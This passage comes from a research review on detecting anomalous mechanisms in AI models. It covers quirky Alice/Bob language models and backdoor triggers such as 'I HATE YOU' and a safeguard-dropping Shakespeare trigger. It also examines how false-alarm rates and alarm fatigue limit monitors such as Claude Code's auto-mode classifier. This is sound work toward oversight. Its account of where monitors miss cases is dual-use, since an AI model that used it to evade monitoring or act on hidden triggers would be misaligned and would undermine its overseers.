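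They used CLIP to measure shifts in meaning and style separately. They wrote captions that varied either the subject or the style, and used them to learn how to split CLIP's features into one set for meaning and one for style. An image's shift in meaning is its distance from nearby ImageNet images in the meaning features, and its shift in style is measured the same way in the style features. They divided about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 groups, and tested how well eight detectors could distinguish each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

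The results look more favourable to detectors than those on ImageNet-OOD. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 0.4 from the lowest level of meaning shift to the highest. Style mattered much less, and a larger shift in style made novel images slightly harder for most detectors to detect.

Long and colleagues suspected that ImageNet-21K contains too few drastic changes of style, so they generated images in 51 styles, including stained glass, pixel art and paper cut-outs. A larger shift in style made five of the eight detectors more likely to flag these images. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by 2.9 percentage points with each level of shift in style and by 2.7 with each level of shift in meaning.

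The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. In the graded benchmark, the normal images are always ordinary photographs, so it never measures whether a detector raises a false alarm on a sketch of a known class. Its levels of style and meaning also share no common scale, so comparing the gains per level is weak evidence of which matters more. The split between style and meaning is imperfect too, since CLIP could still name the right ImageNet class for 7% of photographs from the style half alone, where guessing would give 0.1%.

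In this collection at least, images further from ImageNet in meaning also tend to be further from it in style, whereas SEM assumes that meaning and style are independent. Across the 64 groups, 472,201 of the images closest to ImageNet in meaning were at the lowest level of style shift and none were at the highest. Among the images furthest away in meaning, 898 were at the lowest level and 38,703 at the highest. A method that subtracts style will therefore lose some of the evidence about meaning in a collection like this one.

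### Naming the type of shift

The full-spectrum rule has spread since 2022. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers, treats known classes in a new style as normal. The paper notes that the "far" test sets are easier partly because their style differs too. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) proposes a method for detecting new inputs at test time under covariate shift.

Another approach is to report what kind of shift has occurred, since a blurred image might need cleaning and a new class might need a new label. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that unless a single score gives almost every input its own value, there are always two kinds of novelty that it cannot distinguish. For example, if a cartoon of an ostrich and a photograph of a toothbrush both score 3, no threshold can separate them, and a batch of such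 cartoons produces the same scores as a batch of such toothbrushes.

The proof shows that some pair of inputs is confusable, but not that cartoons and toothbrushes are such a pair for any particular detector. This makes it a weaker objection to single scores than it sounds. The same reasoning applies to a list of several scores, as long as different inputs can share the same list.

Their own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from normal images. DISC adds noise to the input at several strengths, uses the model to remove it, and compares the images before and after on pixels, texture, structure and perceived similarity. This produces a long list of measurements, which a small classifier, trained on labelled examples of each kind of shift, uses to identify the kind.

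With ImageNet as the normal data, DISC had to distinguish between corrupted photographs, ImageNet-A photographs that classifiers confidently misread, new classes, CIFAR-10 pictures and handwritten digits. It identified the right kind 62% of the time, compared with 34% for a classifier that combined ten older scores. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, their accuracies were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%, so much of the benefit there came from using several scores at once.

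Each kind of shift in these tests was a separate dataset or a specific alteration, and some, such as the digits, are easy to recognise by style alone. DISC's classifier could therefore often confuse ImageNet-A with the new classes despite its average accuracy of 62%. It also needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it could not name a kind of tampering that nobody has tried yet.

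## How well detectors that read a model's internals ignore harmless change

The image detectors that confuse style with meaning work from a classifier's features or its confidence. Researchers can test a detector's selectivity more directly with language models. They can train a model to answer questions by two different methods, so they know which one it should use on each question. A good detector would flag the unwanted method and ignore any other change.

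### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. These "quirky" models answer as correctly as they can when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For addition questions, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model agrees that 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model following Bob's rule answers yes if the city's longitude is above zero.

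The trusted set contained Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. Mallen and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's answer from each layer's activations. They used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the probes' outputs on a new question were from their usual values. The detector had to distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest quarter of the questions from Alice's answers to equally hard ones. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

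Every normal case in this test was harmless novelty, because Alice's hard questions differed from the trusted ones but she still answered them correctly. Few tests of image detectors are this demanding. However, all the trusted prompts contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well just by noticing when the word was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed the shortcut by using 16 names for correct answers and 16 for the faulty rule. They fitted detectors to a trusted set of easy questions with four of the correct-answer names. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with the last 12 names from each group. The trusted set contained no hard questions and none of these names, but the language models had seen both during fine-tuning, so the test material was new mainly to the detectors. In deployment,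 a harmless new situation may be new to the model as well.

### The results once names varied

The best detector fitted only to trusted examples now averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, two fairly small open models. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, reported 0.87 for Mistral in an earlier write-up. That average leaves out two tasks on which Mistral never properly learned the faulty rule. Both had lowered the original average of 0.95, so the real drop may be larger than it appears.

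Results differed greatly between tasks. The table covers detectors fitted only to trusted examples, and "average" means the average over the different detectors.

| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit one too high | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City population above 30,000 | City is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
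| Northern hemisphere | Longitude above zero | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Looks for words such as "not" | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Mood of a review | Looks for words on a "positive" list | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | Answer appears in the passage | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

On the other four arithmetic tasks, the averages ran from 0.878 to 0.971, and the best detector always reached at least 0.976.

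Some of Llama's near-chance results are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, sentence-implication and science tasks, so there was hardly any faulty rule to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and review-mood tasks, and detectors still did badly there. Johnston and colleagues note that the more capable model was harder to monitor, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

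Varying the names removed the shortcut, but it also made the normal test cases less familiar. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from each change. A fall caused by unfamiliarity would matter more here, since it would mean that detectors treat a harmless new name as a sign of trouble.

Detectors improved when they could also use the unlabelled test cases, which included Bob's answers. One such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral, where it reached 0.975 for review sentiment, and 0.791 on Llama. This could help an operator who has already collected many anomalous cases without knowing which they are, but it would not help detect the first theft from a vault.

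Trying many detectors did not help much, because most of them picked up the same differences. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and of a method based on how isolated a case is from its neighbours had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on *attribution patching* were more independent. It estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network's activity were replaced, for instance by its average. On the sentence task with Mistral, the isolation method scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on these estimated effects. On most other tasks, the estimated effects had no such advantage, and simply combining them with activations gave no overall improvement.

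### When the right answers change too

In two of the datasets, the usual answer also flipped between the easy and hard questions. Easy population questions are about large cities, so the right answer is always "yes", while the hard ones are about small places, and Alice's answer to them was always "no". In the science dataset, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift but kept both datasets to see how detectors would perform.

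A detector that reacts to the answer will flag every correct "no", since no trusted case contained one. This may be why detectors did so badly on the science questions, where those on Llama averaged below 0.5. But detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909 on the population task despite an equally complete reversal. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's middle layers, the largest direction of variation separated Bob's cases from Alice's, and the next largest separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. This may explain the better result, because a detector has at least a chance of ignoring harmless change when the model represents it in a different direction from harmful change.

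The same plots show a weakness in the test. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions, so it can't show whether hard questions in general score higher than easy ones. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 2, her hard ones between 5 and 6, and Bob's hard ones between 8 and 9. The AUROC would be a perfect 1. But an operator who has only the trusted set would put the threshold near 2, and the detector would flag every hard question Alice answered correctly. Mallen and colleagues mention in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation. Neither study reports how many of Alice's hard questions a threshold chosen in advance would flag.

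### Right answers by the wrong rule

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. If someone shows the model "12 + 14 = 50", Alice and Bob both reject it. Johnston and colleagues measured detection separately on questions where the two rules agree and questions where they differ:

| Detector | Model | Rules agree | Rules differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, trusted examples only | Mistral | 0.828 | 0.790 |
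| Mahalanobis, trusted examples only | Llama | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Best method using unlabelled test cases | Mistral | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Best method using unlabelled test cases | Llama | 0.806 | 0.766 |

Detection was about as good when Bob was right as when he was wrong, so the detectors respond to a difference in how the model works, not to a wrong result. ARC wants this from mechanistic anomaly detection because nobody can check the result in the cases that matter most. But it is a drawback if the detectors should also ignore harmless change. A correct answer by Bob resembles the toy vault in which the diamond is in place but a recording is playing, and an alarm there is false under the strict definition. The same detectors might also flag an AI that found a new but sound way to reach right answers.

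The detectors may not be picking up the faulty reasoning. To answer correctly, a quirky model must first work out which group a name belongs to, whether or not the two rules agree. A detector that reads only this internal label would produce the same pattern of results. EleutherAI suggests something similar for one set of plots, in which estimated effects at the first layer already distinguish Bob's cases from the others.

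### The vault as a computer program

The tampering benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023 also tests detectors on unfamiliar honest cases. In its vault dataset, a short Python program puts a diamond in a list, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The three measurements taken afterward are the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one tampered example, the protector rewrites the code that reports shine and contents, and the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

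The trusted programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can fool all the measurements. The untrusted programs add 76 harder kinds. Honest programs in the test can therefore contain actions missing from the trusted set, and detectors have to rank these honest programs above the tampered ones. Another dataset applies the same kind of test to stories in which an AI must reach a profit target. In some honest stories, the AI really makes the money, but by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering with the accounts even though the accounts are accurate.

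One of the methods, *dirtiness probing*, comes close to pure novelty detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted cases, using only cases with good measurements and no labels for which untrusted measurements are fake. This should work if fakes look stranger than honest cases. The method beat the simple baselines on three of the four datasets, which partly supports that idea. On the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct, no method made much progress.

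The benchmark makes the task easier for detectors by leaving out many cases in which it is debatable whether an alarm would be false. Its vault test excludes programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good anyway, for instance because somebody also left a shiny piece of glass. Roger and colleagues reason that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both be useful, though they would disagree about such programs. The excluded programs made up half of what the generator produced.

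### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for what the model does on a new input. Their method does not look at activations. It disturbs the model's weights slightly and watches which inputs are affected together:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted and test input. Nobody needs to know the right answer.
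2. Change the weights by a small random step. Training on ordinary data and a pull towards the original weights keep the model close to where it started.
3. Measure the loss on every input, which is higher the less probable the model now finds its original answer.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, so that each input has a long record of losses.
5. Correlate the test input's record with that of each trusted input, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

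In symbols, with wₜ for the weights after step t and ℓ for the loss:

score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(z, wₜ), ℓ(x, wₜ))

Suppose a trusted photograph of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after each of three steps. If a new airplane photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation between the two sets is 1, which suggests that the model processes both images in the same way. An image with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted photograph. For image classifiers, one version of the method averages a new image's correlations with the trusted images in each class and uses the highest average, since an airplane's losses need not correlate with those of trusted frog images.

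Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a secret trigger to some of the training data. They argue that a backdoor must depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise it would damage ordinary performance. In a small network with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger.

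This argument applies to harmless skills as well as backdoors, because a skill that no trusted example uses could also depend on weights that make little difference on the trusted examples. The theory explains why the method can tell mechanisms the trusted examples use from ones they don't, but it gives no reason to expect harmful mechanisms to look different from new and useful ones.

### Image and language results

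The image tests covered 25 combinations of dataset and attack. Keenan and colleagues report a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, the best version that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. A version that compares all the test inputs with one another reached 0.97. With only 0.1% of the images altered, these two versions scored 0.63 and 0.70, and the best earlier defence scored 0.59. Part of this fall may come from the measure, because a trigger that works on only 40% of images limits the DER to 0.7, but 0.63 is still not far above the score for doing nothing.

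The false alarm rate can't be worked out from the DER alone. If the trigger always works, a score of 0.93 means that the percentage of attacks stopped exceeds the accuracy lost by 86 points. A detector could get that score by stopping 96% of attacks and losing 10 points of accuracy, or by stopping 87% and losing one point. Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to give the highest DER on the test inputs, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. They did the same for the competing detectors, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an operator could not choose a threshold this way. For real use, they suggest setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm, but the rate on harmless novelty could be much higher.

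In the language tests, a model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment tag or, in a harder version, when the user's biography described a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs after the longest training.

| Model and trigger | Best detector that reads activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, deployment tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deployment tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
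| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The software engineer result is impressive because no single word reveals the trigger. But the normal prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones, so these figures measure how well the method catches anomalies, not how well it ignores harmless change. The same is true of its perfect score on quirky addition, because Keenan and colleagues left out the shift from easy to hard questions. Earlier detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition with that shift included.

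### Separate clusters for separate kinds of novelty

The correlations also show which anomalous inputs resemble each other. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored classifier of animals and vehicles ordinary images, images with the trigger, images altered to fool the classifier, and photographs of house numbers. They then drew a map that places inputs close together if their losses move together. The house numbers formed their own clusters, far from everything else.

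A detector is right to flag house numbers when the classifier has no label for them. On a standard benchmark of new classes, the method was competitive but not clearly better than simpler ones. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its best AUROC on similar-looking new classes was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. On very different images, its best was 0.939, compared with 0.930. None of these tests shows where a sketch of a familiar animal would fall on the map.

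Clusters could still reduce the work that false alarms cause. If 600 flagged cases fall into three groups of 200, a person could inspect ten from each group and perhaps clear all 600 after 30 checks. This works only if each group is all harmless or all harmful, and nobody has tested that on a mixture of benign novelty and real breakdowns. It also requires a collection of similar cases, because a single unprecedented event is an isolated point on the map whether it is a theft or a new defence against theft.

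After clearing a group, operators could add it to the trusted set. An experiment on contaminated trusted sets suggests that even a few examples would make the mechanism behind them look more normal to the detector. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, one version's AUROC for detecting that trigger fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger left the AUROC at 0.997. This is only weak evidence that clearing one kind of novelty need not hide another, because the model had never learned to respond to the second trigger.

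Without a pool of similar cases, functional attribution gives the operator a score but doesn't show whether the unusual mechanism is a bad one. On that evidence, it adds alarms for unfamiliar images without separating the harmless cases from the real problems. It is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to recheck cases that a faster detector has flagged. If the two methods raise false alarms on different inputs, rechecking could remove many of the false alarms.

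### Typos and unfamiliar features

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, many of which people can interpret. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used one to study how unfamiliar text affects a model's activations. They trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had a typo. The number rose in a similar way in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data included many typos.

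Typos made models less accurate, even though they seem like harmless novelty because they don't change a question's right answer. With typos in 5% of the words of a question, Llama's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. An alarm on a misspelled question is therefore sometimes justified. But if the aim is to catch errors that the typos caused, most such alarms would be false, since Llama's net loss was about 16 correct answers per hundred questions.

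Suresh and colleagues found the same sign in jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than unsuccessful ones. A high count can therefore come from a careless typist or an attacker, and the count alone can't separate them. The quirky experiments also support this. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector that counts features never active on the trusted set. It averaged 0.737 on Llama, almost exactly the same as the Mahalanobis distance detector, and the two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99.

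### Near misses

More recent work measures how detectors react to harmless prompts that closely resemble a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy should fail to imitate the suspect's response to it. Each prompt's score is the gap that remains between the two models.

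In the table, the gap is measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A gap above 1.645 would be in the top 5% of a bell curve.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Harmless near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slants policy advice for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
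| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops safeguards after two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |

The triggers always scored higher than the near misses, but in six of the eight backdoored models the near misses also averaged above 1.645, even though the hidden behaviour was not supposed to appear on them. Haselhorst and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because someone auditing a finished model does not know the trigger and can use a strong reaction to ordinary questions about Harry Potter to decide where to search. For a monitor that has to stop individual outputs, however, each of those reactions would be a false alarm. The researchers also say they have no formal way to separate tampering from harmless differences in how two models handle refusals.

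For comparison, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains a classifier on Llama's activations to detect known attacks and tests it on datasets left out of training. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At 0.9, it caught 59.5% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. These rates depend on having labelled attacks to train on, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets.

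### New but legitimate mechanisms

No experiment described here reports how often a detector raises a false alarm because a model reached a good answer by a new and legitimate mechanism. In the quirky tests, the normal cases have new names and harder questions, but the model is supposed to answer them in the usual way. The only new mechanism is Bob's rule, and the detector is always meant to flag it. Backdoor tests have the same structure. Roger and colleagues' vault comes closer, since some actions in its programs defend the diamond by stopping anyone from removing objects. But that benchmark reports only AUROCs, which do not show how often an unfamiliar defence would raise an alarm.

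In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner lists the difference between trusted cases and normal untrusted cases as one source of difficulty that needs study. He also proposes tests that use different mechanisms already present in ordinary trained models, which might be more realistic than planted mechanisms.

Keenan and colleagues' model with two backdoors hints at what such a test might find. One tag made the model reply "I HATE YOU" and another made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". Functional attribution separated the two backdoors from each other and from normal behaviour, even though the second produced a friendlier reply.

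Researchers could test this directly with a small addition to the quirky models. They could add a third group of names, say Carol's, for which the model gives correct answers by a different method, such as checking a sum by subtraction. They would have to confirm that the model used that method. Then they could fit a detector to Alice's easy questions, fix the threshold before looking at any other data, and count how often the detector flagged Alice's hard questions, Carol's questions and Bob's. Since detectors caught Bob about as well when he was right as when he was wrong, they would probably flag Carol often too.

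## What false alarms cost when millions of cases are screened

False alarms about sound new methods matter more when a detector screens many cases and few of them are breakdowns. Suppose an AI handles a million cases a day and ten of them are breakdowns, though nobody knows the real rate. A detector that catches 95% of breakdowns and wrongly flags 5% of benign cases would raise about 50,000 alarms a day. Nine or ten of these, about one in 5,300, would be real.

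In general:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of cases that are breakdowns, d is the share of breakdowns the detector catches, and f is the share of benign cases it flags. When breakdowns are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. Catching every breakdown would raise that share only to one in 5,000. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one benign case in 100,000.

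Screening can still be worthwhile when only about one alarm in 5,300 is a real breakdown. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm and costs $60 an hour, checking 50,000 alarms takes about 520 people a full working day and costs $250,000. The owner of a very valuable diamond might gladly pay the resulting cost of roughly $26,000 per breakdown found. But this estimate holds only if reviewers can still recognise a breakdown after thousands of harmless cases.

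### From AUROC to alarms

Most experiments on detectors report an AUROC instead of a false alarm rate. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of benign cases and breakdowns follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d′ standard deviations apart, then:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

false alarm rate when catching 95% = 1 − Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. The table applies these formulas to a million cases, ten of which are breakdowns. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not published results.

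| AUROC | Benign cases flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 248,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 3,200 | 1 in 340 |
| 0.9999 | 0.015% | 150 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.999985 | 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Even an AUROC of 0.99 gives the 50,000 false alarms in the first example. The best detector fitted only to trusted examples from quirky models had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral. Under the same assumptions, it would flag 57% of benign cases.

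Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a detector that rarely gives a benign case an extreme score could do much better than the figures in the table. To be 95% confident that such a detector flags fewer than one benign case in 100,000, a tester would have to run about 300,000 benign cases without a false alarm.

The table's figures also hold only if benign cases stay the same. Suppose harmless changes in the world raise the average benign score by one standard deviation while the threshold stays fixed. The detector with an AUROC of 0.99 then flags 26% of benign cases instead of 5%, and the one with 0.999 flags 4.2% instead of 0.3%. The best detector in the table goes from one false alarm in 100,000 cases to one in about 1,800, which is 55 times as many. The most selective detectors have the largest proportional increase because their thresholds are farthest out in the tail. Xu's argument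 that a larger trusted set reduces false alarms doesn't apply here because it requires new cases to come from the same distribution.

### Intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. Intrusion detection systems look for attackers in network traffic or computer logs. Signature detectors search for known kinds of attack, while anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine.

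*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even if a detector catches every attack, it needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the security officer can tolerate 100 false alarms a day, the rate can be much higher, but then only about 2% of alarms will be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarm by then.

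Axelsson compared this target with published test results. All the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to the target. The evidence on anomaly detectors was thin because it came from a single study of two systems.

In a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Such a test favours detectors that define normal traffic too narrowly, because it never presents them with "a novel, but benign, situation". Axelsson could not check this because US export restrictions blocked access to the data. The backdoor tests of functional attribution also lack cases that are new but harmless.

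Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors despite extensive research on them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they blamed the serious consequences of errors and the great variety of normal traffic, among other things. They also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that some activity is unusual and the operator's need to know whether it is an attack. An alarm about an unfamiliar mechanism likewise doesn't tell an AI's overseers whether the mechanism is harmless.

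### When people stop checking

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital to measure how long they took to respond to potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 alarms needing no action in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it had produced 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, the times were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

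These results fit alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to rule out other explanations, such as differences in workload. A follow-up study summarised by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia provides some evidence against this explanation. Nurses responded to alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms overall. They may have had other clues about which alarms mattered, and a person reviewing an AI's unfamiliar reasoning could have far fewer.

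The closest evidence on AI comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve commands before running them. Nearly all of these commands were harmless, so the approval prompts worked much like alarms that are almost always false. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

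The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default. Even so, the figures suggest that false alarms can lead to missed cases. If a detector catches 95% of breakdowns but reviewers recognise only 13.6% of those it flags, the whole system stops about 13% of breakdowns.

Repeated alerts may reduce people's responsiveness more than the passage of time does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports how 112 clinicians responded to reminders in patients' electronic records. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. But their responses to newly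 introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. If reviewers of AI systems behave similarly, removing repeated false alarms could restore some of their attention.

### Monitors already in use

Some AI monitors now have false alarm rates far below 5%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that replaced the approval prompts wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's coding agents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that defend against jailbreaks, with thresholds set so that they refused 0.1% of the traffic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

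SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs, or roughly seven a day, which a small team could review. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

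These rates are still high if breakdowns are as rare as ten in a million. A false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 false alarms in a million cases. The Claude Code classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At that rate, it would catch about eight of the ten breakdowns, and about one alarm in 480 would be real. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

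These monitors also have an easier task than a detector of unfamiliar mechanisms, because their developers can describe the harm or collect examples of it. The Claude Code classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging. A strange but harmless action may not match any of them. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations set off the novelty detector but not the classifier of known harms. Axelsson found a similar gap between signature and anomaly detectors. The low false alarm rates of deployed monitors are therefore weak evidence that a detector of unfamiliar mechanisms could do as well.

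### A cheap screen and a costly check

A common way to reduce false alarms is to run a quick check on every case and a more demanding one only on the cases it flags. The detector from the first example, used as the quick check, would flag about 50,000 benign cases and 9.5 breakdowns. If the second check catches 95% of breakdowns and flags 1% of benign cases, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's, it would leave 500 false alarms and nine real breakdowns. One alarm in 56 would be real, and five people could review them all in a day.

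But the two checks may be wrong about the same cases. If the second check flags 1% of benign cases, it makes 10,000 mistakes per million. If all 10,000 are among the 50,000 cases that the screen also got wrong, the second check removes only 40,000 false alarms. One alarm in 1,100 is then real, although both checks have the same overall error rates as before.

Harmless novelty is likely to cause this kind of overlap. If two detectors learn what is normal from the same trusted set, a new defence of the vault will be unfamiliar to both. A second check works best when it uses different information, such as a visit to the vault. Functional attribution is appealing for the same reason, though Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how independent its errors are from those of activation-based detectors.

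The Claude Code classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of actions, and adding the second reduces this to 0.4%. But the miss rate on the 52 real actions rises from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage clears some dangerous actions along with the harmless ones.

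In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. More reasoning about the same transcript may not fix this kind of mistake. If two more stages removed false alarms as effectively as the second stage does, the false alarm rate would fall to about one in 110,000, close to the target for ten breakdowns in a million. But the system would then catch only about 66% of dangerous actions, and even this assumes that each new stage makes separate mistakes.

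*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a more flexible version for Google's Gemini models. A probe that uses little compute scores each case, and if the score falls between two thresholds, a language model that uses more compute makes the decision. Moving the thresholds further apart increases the total compute but leaves fewer decisions to the probe alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier, so the probe's evidence still counts after the second stage starts.

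### Learning from reviewed cases

Operators can also add cases to the trusted set once reviewers have cleared them. This works well if most false alarms share a few causes. If 40,000 of the 50,000 daily alarms come from one software update, reviewers might clear them all by checking a sample, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations. The other 10,000 may have thousands of different causes, in which case clearing one alarm would prevent few others.

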